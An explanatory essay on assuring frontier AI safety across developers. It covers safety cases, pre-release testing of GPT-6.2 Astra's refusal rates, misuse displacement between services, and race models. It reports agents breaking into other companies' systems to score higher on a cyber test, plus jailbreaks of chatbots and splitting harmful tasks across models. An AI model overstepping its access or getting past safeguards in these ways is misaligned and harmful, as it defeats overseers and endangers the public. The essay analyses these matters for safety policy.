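# Frontier AI safety across all major developers: whether assurance of one is enough

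## What is safety assurance, and which developers build frontier models?

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence and argument that someone has checked, that a system's risks are acceptably low under stated conditions of use. Its main instrument is the safety case, a structured argument, with its evidence attached, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". A system therefore can't be assured safe in general, only for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965 and that the car industry and healthcare have taken it up since.

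Since about 2024, researchers and AI companies have tried to do something similar for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier while its performance on broad tests is no more than a year behind the best. Several companies now sell such models to the same public, but most of the evidence that a model is safe concerns one company's model at one point in time.

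### The chain of assurance for one model

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, gave an early outline of how assurance might work: assess the risks, let outsiders scrutinise the assessment, decide on that basis whether and how to release the model, and monitor it after release. Practice in late 2026 follows roughly this order. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an independent evaluator of biological risks examined the model in the three weeks before.

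Safety assurance starts with describing a risk in enough detail that someone can test for it. Evaluators call this threat modelling. They work out who might do harm, what they would need, and which of those needs a model could supply. In biology, for example, companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, and one worry is that a model could help a customer get around the screening. Developers set out the risks they track in a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities trigger which protections. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

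Evaluators next test the model's capabilities. They want to know the most it can do, so they ask for versions with the protections off. SecureBio received a "railfree" variant of Astra, with no biological safeguards, which scored 69.8% on a test of evading DNA screening. The railfree version of the earlier GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.8%. On a set of hard virology questions, a variant without the external filters scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The 61% excludes questions the model refused, so it measures what the model knows rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

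What a customer could get from Astra depends on its safeguards, which need a separate test. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate programs called classifiers scan the traffic and block what gets past those refusals. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the screening-evasion requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same condition. Sometimes the variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. This offered some protection, but a user could still apply the method to a dangerous one. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100%. The variants with full production safeguards had always refused 100%, so a tester who saw only the finished product would have missed the weakness. It mattered because users can sometimes get around classifiers, and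 because a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

Scores alone do not show that a model is safe. A safety case uses them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) breaks safety cases down into claims, arguments and evidence. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but does not regulate them, have sketched two kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model could not do the harmful thing even if somebody wanted it to. A control argument is that the model might be able to, but the measures around it would stop the harm. OpenAI's own assessment, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), puts Astra at the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability and at "Critical" for cybersecurity. An inability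 argument looks hard to make in either field, so the case for Astra relies on its safeguards.

Engineers from older industries criticise how AI companies do this. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished, and then argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout the design, which tests then confirm. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose view they discuss, argues instead that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, and that writing a safety case may distort their judgement. The Astra episode gives the engineers some support. Testing caught a fault and OpenAI fixed it, but the refusal scores do not explain why a behaviour present in earlier models had almost disappeared. There is also no settled science on how much risk is too much. *Open Problems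 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes the lack of stable consensus and adds that some emerging AI practices may undermine established risk management.

Then someone other than the author has to check the argument. These checks vary a lot in how much they are worth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

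The developer has to keep checking for risks after release, because users find new ways to use the model and the product changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold.

### What the result belongs to

A result from this chain applies to one version of a model, with one set of safeguards, deployed in one way. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold.

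The Astra tests show the effect of safeguards unusually clearly because, according to SecureBio, all the variants share one underlying checkpoint, a saved state of the model's trained parameters. On the same task, the refusal rate was 0% for the railfree variant, about 2% for the early variant without classifiers, and 100% for the rest. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra helps people evade DNA screening therefore depends on the variant.

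Versions change too, often under an unchanged name. OpenAI updated two smaller models in October 2026 and published new safety tests for them in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). When early reviewers complained about GPT-6.2, the company replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). That matters little for a product review, but a safety tester can easily end up in the same position. SecureBio, for example, got its first access on October 26, received new launch candidates on November 6 and had to deliver its final report a week later.

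How a developer deploys a model is the easiest part to overlook. It can connect a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model, all without changing any parameters. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". They point out that a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still contribute to the same harm as part of an agent, a program that chains many steps and tools with little supervision.

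Assurance does not transfer to another company's model, because that model has different training and different filters, and Astra's score does not measure it. The threat model, the test questions, and the experience of an auditor who has worked with several companies can be reused. They reduce the work of the second assessment but do not replace it.

Assurance of one model does not automatically carry over to the same company's next model either. The drop in refusals from 100% to 2.1% happened between Astra and its predecessor, which OpenAI had released about ten weeks earlier. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its training) had weakened, and adjusted the models in response, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model. Even two models released on the same day can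 differ. OpenAI rated Astra "High" for the ability to speed up AI research, but rated the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that threshold.

If a new model is no more capable than the last and has the same protections, much of the old safety argument should still apply, and repeating all the work wastes scarce testers' time. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the EU's code of practice for AI developers does not require a company to hire outside evaluators for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". But someone has to establish that the model is similar, and in Astra's case it took a test to reveal that one safeguard had not carried over.

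### The developers

A developer is the organisation that trains a model. The table lists the developers that matter most as of early December 2026. Its last column concerns weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access to the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

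| Developer | Country | Leading model | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | No |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | No |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 | No |
| SpaceX (includes xAI) | United States | Grok 4.7 | No |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.1 (July; may have a successor) | No |
| Microsoft | United States | MAI family; current version uncertain | Uncertain |
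| Amazon | United States | Ergo (newest release) | Yes |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 | Yes |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot); DeepSeek and Qwen families | Mostly |

The top two rows are based on the companies' own announcements, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some other rows are less firmly sourced. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.5 in July, and by December the security company Gray Swan was already testing Grok 4.7 for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a Gemini 4 model in October. The two Western open-weight entries are very recent. The Next Web reported Mistral's release in late October, and The Rundown AI reported in December that Amazon was pitching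 Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. A table like this goes out of date in weeks, which is a problem for any regime that relies on a list of names.

The open-weight rows also need a different kind of assurance. A closed developer can run classifiers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns and withdraw the product. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Anthropic had to withdraw earlier versions of Fable and Mythos after a US government directive. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do none of these things, and a user with some skill can train the refusals away. The railfree test describes a bad case for a closed model, but for an open-weight model it is probably close to the case that the argument has to start from. Brundage and colleagues limit their auditing scheme to closed models partly because the safeguards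 and governance around open weights are so different. Closed weights can also be stolen, and a thief could run the copy without any of the developer's filters.

### Company, model and service

When a government says that its safety regime "covers" a developer, it may mean the company, the model, or the service that someone sells in its market. A regime covers one of these without the others more often than one might expect.

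Anthropic's latest release, for example, offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all eligible users, while Mythos lacks those safeguards and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has approved. Assessing the model would mean measuring its capabilities once, but assessing the services would require two safety arguments, one based on Fable's filters and the other on how well Anthropic vets the organisations that use Mythos. The company selling a service may also differ from the model's developer, as when a cloud provider offers another company's model.

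Assessing the whole company covers things that the other two approaches miss, such as unreleased research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the error of auditing the best-behaved of a developer's systems and treating it as typical. They argue for assessing the whole company, including how it guards its weights and who may overrule the safety staff. This requires giving the assessor far more access, and assessing a company's habits still does not measure what a particular model can do. Existing laws mix the approaches. California's rules apply to developers who train sufficiently large models, while the EU's apply to models that companies place on its market.

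Whether assurance of one developer is enough also depends on its purpose. A hospital choosing one service may need only evidence about that service's supplier, provided the evidence is current and fits the hospital's use. But if a government is worried about someone getting help with a biological weapon, that person could turn to any developer in the table, so evidence about one may not be enough.

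## How much risk remains if only one developer's models are made safe?

Suppose each developer has some chance of causing a severe incident in a given year, either because its model helps someone carry out an attack or because the model does serious damage on its own. Call that chance p. Suppose also that the developers fail independently, so that trouble at one company makes trouble at another neither more nor less likely. A year then passes safely only if every developer gets through it, and the chance of at least one severe incident is

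1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing an incident in a given year. The chance of at least one incident that year is then 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). Making one developer perfectly safe lowers it to 7.8%, while halving the risk at all five lowers it to 4.9%. Nobody has measured the real risk per developer, but the proportional reductions are much the same for any small figure. Over ten years, the chance of at least one incident is 64% if nothing changes, 55% if one developer is perfectly safe, and 39% if all five halve their risk.

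When the risks are small, the total is close to their sum, so making one developer safe removes roughly that developer's share, or a fifth if there are five equal developers. If the leader's risk is 6% and four others are at 1% each, the total is 9.7%. Making the leader safe reduces it to 3.9%, which is lower than if every developer halved its risk. As a rough rule, making one developer safe reduces the total more than halving the risk at all of them if that developer accounts for more than half of the total.

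| Yearly risk at each developer | Total | Leader perfectly safe | Risk halved at all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five at 2% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Leader at 6%, four others at 1% | 9.7% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| One follower at 6%, leader and three others at 1% | 9.7% | 8.8% | 4.9% |

As the last row shows, assuring the most prominent developer's models removes very little risk if that developer is also one of the most careful.

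Counting disasters won't show which row is correct, because all three have nearly the same total, about one bad year in ten, and even decades of records would hold only a few incidents. The evidence has to be indirect. If the leader's model can do something dangerous that no other model can, the risk is probably concentrated in that model. Near-miss reports would also help if every developer used the same reporting method, as would tests that attack several companies' safeguards in the same way. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, ran such a test for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the cost of breaking four leading models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. The two models whose safeguards held came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also among the leaders in capability. For misuse, at least, this seems to fit the last row better than the middle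 one. However, this is only one test from July, and all four companies have since released newer models.

### When developers fail together

The formula assumes independence, which may not hold because developers train on much of the same text, hire from the same pool of researchers and copy each other's methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

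For two developers, the chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this standard formula to study models that accept the same false claim. When they read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. So a change of family helped less than one might hope. Put 0.26 into the formula for two developers at 2% each, and the chance that both fail in the same year rises from 0.04% to 0.55%. The chance that at least one fails drops a little, from 3.96% to 3.45%, because more of the failures now fall in the same years.

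This calculation applies a number from true-or-false questions to disasters, so it shows only the direction of the effect. The effect is clearer in the extreme case, where developers' failures coincide as much as possible. If five developers each have a 2% annual risk and always fail in the same years, the total risk is 2%, and making one of them safe leaves it at 2%. If the leader's risk is 6% and the others each have a 1% risk, and the others fail together and only in years when the leader does, the total is 6% and making the leader safe cuts it to 1%. Correlation therefore makes assurance of one developer less valuable when developers have similar risks, and more valuable when the leader's risk is much higher than the others'.

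Correlation also makes "at least one incident" a poorer measure, since a year in which five developers fail counts the same as a year in which one does. The expected number of developers with an incident doesn't depend on correlation. If five developers each have a 2% annual risk, the expected number is 0.10 a year, and making one of them safe lowers it to 0.08. This is the better measure if five failures do five times the damage of one.

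Different developers' safeguards seem to fail together to some extent. A US watchdog got four leading chatbots to supply information for hypothetical attacks after they initially refused, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Attackers can also use a weakness found in one model against another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they may study an open-weight model, where nobody is monitoring them, to find flaws in similar closed models.

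When developers' models share a flaw, a tester who finds it at one developer has learned something about the rest. Assurance of one developer could therefore help protect the public from flaws in other companies' models too, provided those companies hear about the flaw and fix it. Few researchers have worked on any of this. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviewed research on AI safety and AI ethics. Its rarest theme was the idea that "individual safety does not establish collective safety", and only six papers bridged the two fields on it.

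### Displacement of misuse

Making one developer's models safe can increase the risk of deliberate misuse at the others, because a person whom one service turns away can go to another. The analysis so far has assumed that the risk at the others stays the same, which is too optimistic for misuse.

If one service blocks 99% of harmful attempts and another blocks 60%, the chance that both block someone who tries each once is 0.99 × 0.60, or 59.4%. That person therefore succeeds about 41% of the time. With the weaker service alone, the figure would be 40%, so the stronger service's safeguards do almost nothing to stop them. Raising the stronger service's block rate to 99.9% would only reduce the chance of success from 40.6% to 40.1%, while raising the weaker service's to 90% would reduce it to 11%.

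The example assumes that the person knows about both services, can get access to both and is willing to try again. It also assumes that the attempts are independent, although this matters little here because the weaker service lets 40% through even with complete overlap. Finally, it assumes that the person tries each service only once. Ten independent tries at the weaker service would succeed more than 99% of the time, but repeated tries also give the company more chances to notice and close the account. FAR.AI describes misuse as a race in which the attacker may find a vulnerable model, settle for something less harmful, or attract enough attention to get caught. A strong service still helps by using up the attacker's time.

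The result depends most on the assumption that the weaker service's model is good enough for the job. If its answers are useful only a quarter of the time, the chance of success falls from 41% to 11%. If they are useless, it falls to 1%, and the strong safeguards then provide nearly all the protection.

Less capable models often seem good enough for ordinary hacking. Lawfare, a national security publication, describes an attacker who gave Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 vague, low-skill prompts and let the models fill in the gaps. It argues that the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. For harder work, the evidence is mixed. In March, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reported that criminals wanted to run their own unrestricted models but mostly found them disappointing.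 One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". By June, the security company ReliaQuest (2026) was reporting that criminals now preferred open-weight models, which are weaker than frontier models but more predictable. Both companies sell security products and rely heavily on criminals' forum posts, so it is hard to tell whether behaviour changed in those three months or the two firms were reading posts by different people.

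Logs of what attackers did would be better evidence than forum posts. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos group studied chat histories that hackers had accidentally left exposed and found that the hackers mostly used closed models. This is evidence against a general move to open-weight models, although the logs came from machines running commercial tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so the sample is biased towards closed models. People blocked by one closed service may still move to another, since the forum users in Check Point Research's digest were recommending commercial providers to each other as less restrictive.

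In at least one documented case, a model's refusal failed to stop a plan. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned locally run Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, but also hundreds of human staff, so either another model or people may have done the planning. The campaign had little effect, and the most-viewed video OpenAI found had four views. A refusal by one company's model may not stop a determined group, but this case can't show how much the group lost by doing without that model.

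Attackers can also split a job between models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to research phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company is seeing such combinations more often. An unguarded model is therefore less reassuring than it might seem, even if it is less capable. A person could use the strong, well-guarded model for the difficult parts that look harmless, and a weak model that doesn't refuse for the openly harmful parts.

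Making one developer's models safe reduces the total risk by less than calculated earlier if attackers switch to other developers' models. Suppose five developers each carry a 2% risk, all of it from misuse, and one becomes perfectly safe. If every would-be attacker moves to the other four and succeeds as often there, the risk at each rises to 2.5% and the total returns to 9.6%. If only half of the risk moves, the total is 8.7%, compared with 7.8% if none does.

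### Weakest links, best shots and sums

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. A company pays for its own safety measures, but the benefits go mostly to others, so companies may do too little and rely on each other's efforts.

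How much one developer's safety effort achieves depends on how developers' efforts combine. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished three kinds of public good. The public gets the total of all contributions to a summed good, only the smallest contribution to a weakest-link good, and only the largest to a best-shot good. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains this with city walls. Defence is a summed good if a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, a weakest-link good if the enemy will come over at the lowest point, and a best-shot good if the city has several walls and only the highest matters. One excellent developer is therefore enough if AI safety is a best-shot good, but if it is a weakest-link good, improving one developer makes no difference unless that developer was the worst.

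The risk of misuse depends mostly on the least safeguarded model that an attacker can access and that is capable of the task. An attacker who wants help with a phishing email can choose from many such models. For a difficult step in making a biological weapon, there may be only two or three, and the safeguards on models that can't help with that step don't matter for this risk.

Someone trying to steal model weights needs only one copy, and will prefer the least protected developer among those whose models are worth stealing. Anderljung and colleagues expected attempts at theft to grow more sophisticated as models became more expensive to build. If the thief then publishes the weights, the careful developers' safeguards no longer keep that level of capability from the public. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that moderately strong security suits current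 models, but that assurance of safety would take the top level on a scale of security standards. Even so, the article advises a safety-minded company against adopting that level on its own, partly because less safe companies are pressing it to move quickly. One developer's model can also be used to attack another developer. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three researchers did this in September 2026, though breaking into a company is a long way from copying its weights.

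Loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it, looks more like a sum. Nobody is searching for the weakest model, so each developer adds its own risk to the total, as in the example with five independent developers. A careful developer can reduce its own risk to zero but no further, so its safety work can't offset the damage if a rival's model escapes control.

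Defensive uses of AI come closest to a "best shot" problem, where one developer's success can protect everyone. If one developer's model finds a serious flaw in widely used software and its maintainers fix it, everyone who installs the fix is safer, whatever the other developers do. But every hospital and water company has to install the fix itself, and an attacker can look for one that hasn't.

Whether developers would supply enough safety without government intervention depends partly on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary effort falls short by less for weakest-link goods than for summed ones, and by more for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. Anyone who contributes less to a weakest-link good lowers its level for everyone, including themselves,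 so nobody can free-ride. This seems encouraging for misuse, but the incentive works well only when the contributors are alike.

In Varian's model, where participants differ in their costs and benefits, effort above the lowest level costs money and adds nothing. Each participant therefore matches the least careful one, up to the level it would choose for itself, and the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all. Adding participants tends to lower that level, because it raises the chance that one of them finds care very expensive. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports experiments in which people had to reach a target without knowing exactly where it lay. The uncertainty did particular harm to weakest-link groups, because nobody could make up for a member who gave too little. AI developers are in roughly this position,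 since there is no agreement on how strong safeguards need to be.

The model doesn't fit AI perfectly. It predicts that careful developers will sink to the level of the careless, but FAR.AI found that safeguards vary very widely. Presumably some companies have private reasons for strong safeguards, such as their reputation, their customers' demands or fear of liability. With safeguards this uneven, the public isn't getting the full benefit of what the careful companies spend on preventing misuse. Varian's remedy for weakest-link goods is a standard of due care, under which a company is liable for the damage only if it falls short. FAR.AI proposes a similar minimum standard for safeguards, but without the liability. It consists entirely of defences that some developers already run, so bringing the weaker companies up to it should take engineering effort but no new science.

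### The case for concentrating on the leader

A regulator with limited staff might still prefer to assign most of them to one company, on the grounds that the most capable model is the most dangerous. The US government acted roughly on this view in June 2026, when it effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, as the advocacy group ARI recounts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

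The argument holds only while one model has a capability that others lack, and that doesn't last. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier on hacking tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. More than one developer may also be at the frontier at once. Two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen both came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

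Suppose the leader starts the year with a yearly risk of 6% and four followers with 1% each, and a regulator makes the leader perfectly safe. If the followers stay at 1%, the total risk for the year is 3.9%. If they reach the leader's old capability after six months without its new safeguards, and their yearly risk rises to 6% each, the total is 13.4%. Covering the leader first still makes sense in this example, because the total would be 18.6% if the leader had also stayed at 6%. But the regulator has only about six months before each follower is as risky as the leader was. It has no such delay for harms that need only a moderately capable model, because having the most capable model adds little risk once several models are good enough.

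The argument holds best for a capability that has just appeared and for loss of control, where the danger plausibly keeps rising with capability. It may also hold for longer than the 4 to 7 months, because AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026, and because the comparison covers only hacking.

A more hopeful argument is that a safe leader can protect everyone from unsafe followers. If defenders get the best model first, they can use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. For this reason, AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. In late August 2026, more than 100 signatories of an open letter, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that there was limited time to prepare hospitals, technology firms and other companies for AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI,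 Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*).

This is the best-shot case, and it deserves to be taken seriously in cybersecurity. A software fix can reach millions of machines in days, and the leader has commercial reasons to sell defensive tools. Blomquist and colleagues, borrowing a term from the economist Mancur Olson, suggest that a leading state could be a "privileged group", an actor that gains enough from a public good to supply it whatever the others do. A leading company might be one too. Yet Hirshleifer found that best-shot goods are the most underprovided, because everyone can wait for somebody else to provide them. Defence also depends on organisations installing the fixes within the window, and many are slow. In biology the window looks much too short, since a vaccine or a stockpile of protective equipment usually takes longer than a few months to develop, produce and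 distribute. The leader's model might help design these and still not protect people in time. Where defence does work, safeguards on the followers' models make it more effective by giving defenders longer to prepare.

For harm that comes from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, five developers should not be counted as five equal risks if one of them serves most of the users. If one company handles 70% of conversations and its model errs as often as the others, fixing that model removes 70% of the expected harm, however many companies share the rest. A regulator mainly worried about such harm could reasonably start with the largest company and take the others in order of size.

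Market share is a weaker guide to deliberate misuse, because a determined attacker needs only one service that will help, and a company with 1% of the market can provide it. Transmit Security, a vendor, cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that criminal forums mention ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model, but some of those mentions may be complaints. One forum member quoted by ReliaQuest called the GPT models "unusable for a long time now". Popularity probably does indicate where casual offenders start, and many of them may give up after a refusal, so strong safeguards at the biggest service prevent some harm.

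## Can one developer stay careful when its competitors do not?

A developer's level of care can change from one model to the next. Safety work takes computing power, staff and time, and how far the lost time sets a developer back depends on what its rivals do in the meantime.

Some of these burdens became public in August 2026, after a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and another company while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successes) and new security standards that brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training runs were still on hold at that point. Constantin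 (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, so a rival without it could do roughly a fifth more work on the same machines.

Safety problems also tend to turn up just before a release, when delay is most expensive. In early 2025, Anthropic was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet while competitors hurried out their own models, and was about to close an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Even a careful company in that position can let its standards slip, for example by shortening a test by a week because the last model passed. Its rivals can then do the same.

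### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so each increase in safety slows the team by an equal amount, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

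A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of an equally safe rival is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it ε × se/µ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The cut therefore costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

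s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

When more teams compete, each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, but it still gains as much from cutting safety, so every team cuts safety further.

The table applies the paper's formulas to capabilities between 0 and 2. It gives the chance of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
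|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing the teams' capabilities raises the danger because a leader can see when a rival is close and cut safety in response, which a team that knows nothing cannot do. When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team wins, but it has to give up enough safety to make overtaking it pointless. If it leads by Δ, its safety level can be no higher than Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At the maximum enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster. With two such teams and capabilities between 0 and 2, the lead is smaller than 1 in three cases out of four, and the leader cuts its safety in all of them.

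However, adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Frontier developers in 2026 are closer to all knowing each other's capabilities, since anyone can look up how a rival's latest model scores.

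In this model, a rule that binds only one team can raise the risk. With three teams of capability 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9, an enmity of 1 and no rule, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. If a law forces complete safety on the leader alone, its score falls to 0.5, leaving the race to the other two, whose capabilities differ by only 0.1. The second team then wins with a safety level of 0.1, so the risk rises to 90%. If the law binds all three, the leader still wins and the risk is zero. The increase under the one-team rule depends on the second team having a close rival of its own. With just two closely matched teams, binding one of them lowers the risk, because the other can win while keeping most of its precautions.

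### Which assumptions matter

These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that there is one prize and that only the winner's safety counts, so they are not forecasts. In today's market several developers sell at once, and the one in second place still has a good business. The race would look more like the model if AI systems took over most of the work of building their successors, since a small lead could then grow quickly.

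The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *ai arms race* objected that a team may need some safety for its AI to work in the real world at all. This seems right for reliability, but less so for refusing to help with a biological weapon, since few paying customers would notice such refusals.

Finally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every firm, so a careful team's precautions don't protect it if another team wins. Companies normally delay a risky investment when a mistake would be expensive. But in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), if coming second is bad enough and everyone shares the catastrophe, the players race however large the catastrophe is. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that the risk falls on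 the unsafe developer itself. Unsafe developers in that model still move faster and save money, but they may also ruin themselves, so a patient competitor has some hope of winning.

Both assumptions are partly true. A company suffers, as OpenAI did, when its agents break into other firms' systems, but if its model helps somebody start an epidemic, the harm falls on everyone, including the company.

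### When cooperation pays

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked when a developer would rationally hold back. The answer depends on how likely it thinks its rivals are to do the same, and on how it values four outcomes. Write p for that likelihood. Let a be the value to the developer if everyone is careful, b if it is careful alone, c if it is careless while others are careful, and d if everyone is careless. Being careful is the better choice when

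p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose the outcome is worth 4 to a developer if everyone is careful (a), 3 if it exploits careful rivals (c), 2 if no one is careful (d) and 0 if it is careful alone (b). The developer should then be careful if it thinks the chance that its rivals will be too is more than two in three. If b rises to 1, the threshold falls to one in two. But if c is 5, the developer does better by being careless, however likely its rivals are to be careful. That is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

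*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the real payoffs look like this, arguing that people overestimate the prize and that a racer harms itself by making its opponents more likely to race. If so, better information about the payoffs might be enough to slow everyone down. Each developer would still need to know that the others had slowed down, which is hard to see from outside.

Askell and colleagues suggested joint research and more openness to oversight to build trust. Under a more demanding scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer would stop some work whenever its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would then hear about the failure and pause related work until adequate precautions were in place. Competition law is one obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel. Anthropic has asked regulators to say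 what safety coordination the law permits.

### What the safety frameworks allow

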